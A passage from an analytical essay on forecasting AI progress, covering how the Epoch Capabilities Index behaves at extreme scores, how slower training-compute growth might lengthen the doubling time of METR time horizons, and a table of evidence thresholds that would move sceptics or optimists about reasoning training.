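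The index corrects for this by estimating C directly, but its estimates are less reliable when scores are very high or very low. On a test of 100 questions, going from 97 to 98 correct answers raises the estimate of capability ten times as much as going from 50 to 51, so a single faulty question near the top can create the appearance of progress or hide real progress. Near the bottom, Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests because few models had yet done well on them. The latest scores are therefore the most likely to change, and they also matter most for detecting a slowdown.

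Even with harder tests, the index leaves out work that nobody knows how to grade, so it could keep rising after progress on that work had stopped.

### Forecasts if compute grows more slowly

Slower growth in compute is the most foreseeable cause of a slowdown, and Ho and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of its effect. They modelled capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is training compute, log is the natural logarithm, k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. From three families of Meta's Llama models they estimated k at 0.168. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Compute growing fourfold a year adds 0.168 × log 4 ≈ 0.23, which makes 0.53 in total. That is close to the 0.55 a year they measured at the frontier.

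They also found that METR's time horizons rise roughly in proportion to e^(3.69C). Together, the two formulas show how quickly horizons would double if compute growth slowed while algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

That condition may not hold, because researchers need compute to develop better algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the growth rate of time horizons should therefore be proportional to the growth rate of compute. The table applies both assumptions to the same starting point, using ECI points calculated from Ho and colleagues' scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

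| Growth in training compute | ECI points a year if algorithms are unaffected | Doubling time of horizons if algorithms are unaffected | Doubling time if progress is proportional to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 13 | 4.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Twofold a year | 10 | 5.5 months | 8.5 months |
| None | 7 | 7.6 months | no growth |

If algorithms kept improving regardless of compute, even a complete halt in compute growth would only slow the ECI's growth to about its pace before April 2024. Halving compute's growth rate would reduce the ECI's annual gain by 3 points, and an analyst might need well over a year to notice. If algorithmic progress depends on compute, the same halving would cut the ECI's annual gain in half, and an analyst would notice much sooner.

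These numbers are rough. Depending on which Llama family k is taken from, improvement with no growth in compute ranges from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so horizons could take from four and a half months to nearly two years to double. The Llama models also predate reasoning training, and k may be different for RL compute. METR's current tasks cannot be used to test the forecast, because the best models are already too capable for those tasks to measure.

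### Observations that should change minds

Sceptics and optimists can agree in advance on what evidence would count against their views. The thresholds below are judgements, but most are based on the figures above. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the pace of the ECI are 6 to 11 points a year before the speed-up and 13 to 18 after it, so a result between 11 and 13 should not change either side's view. The token thresholds allow for some error around the yearly halving that Ord's rule predicts. The wait for training curves is based on the 20 months that compute takes to increase tenfold when it grows fourfold a year.

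| Evidence | Should move a sceptic | Should move an optimist | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the ECI records set in 2027 | Rises at least 13 points a year | Rises 11 points a year or less | Until January 2028 |
| Gap between ECI records | No gap longer than four months | A gap of more than six months, with no known pause and the last record no longer above trend | 12 months |
| Held-out curve for one base model with fixed answer length | A second tenfold increase in RL compute adds at least three-quarters as many points as the one before | It adds less than half as many, and the same happens with the next base model | About 20 months for each tenfold increase |
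| Tokens needed to match the best score of a year earlier | Half as many or fewer | More than three-quarters as many | 12 months |
| Tests whose authors chose the tasks without trying them on current models | Best score rises by 20 points or more from a starting point between 20% and 60% | It rises by less than 5 points | 12 months |
| Pass@1,024 before and after long RL on a large open model | Rises by 10 points or more in most subjects | Falls in most subjects, whatever the training mixture | 12 months, or the next suitable release |

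The first two rows concern overall progress, and only the training curves, token counts and pass@k bear directly on reasoning training. If the index slowed to 10 points a year while held-out curves kept their slope, optimists about reasoning training would have no reason to change their minds, though they should expect less progress until compute grew faster again. If the index kept rising while the curves flattened on two base models in a row, sceptics would be right about reasoning training, but AI as a whole would still be progressing.

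The waiting times hold only if developers keep training and releasing models. An announced pause by one company hardly affects the index, but a pause by several should extend the wait by at least the length of the pause. A line fitted to the records set in 2027 will be the first proper test of Ord's forecast of a slowdown. At the recent rate, there should be about seven records that year, enough to distinguish a rise of 8 points a year from one of 15.
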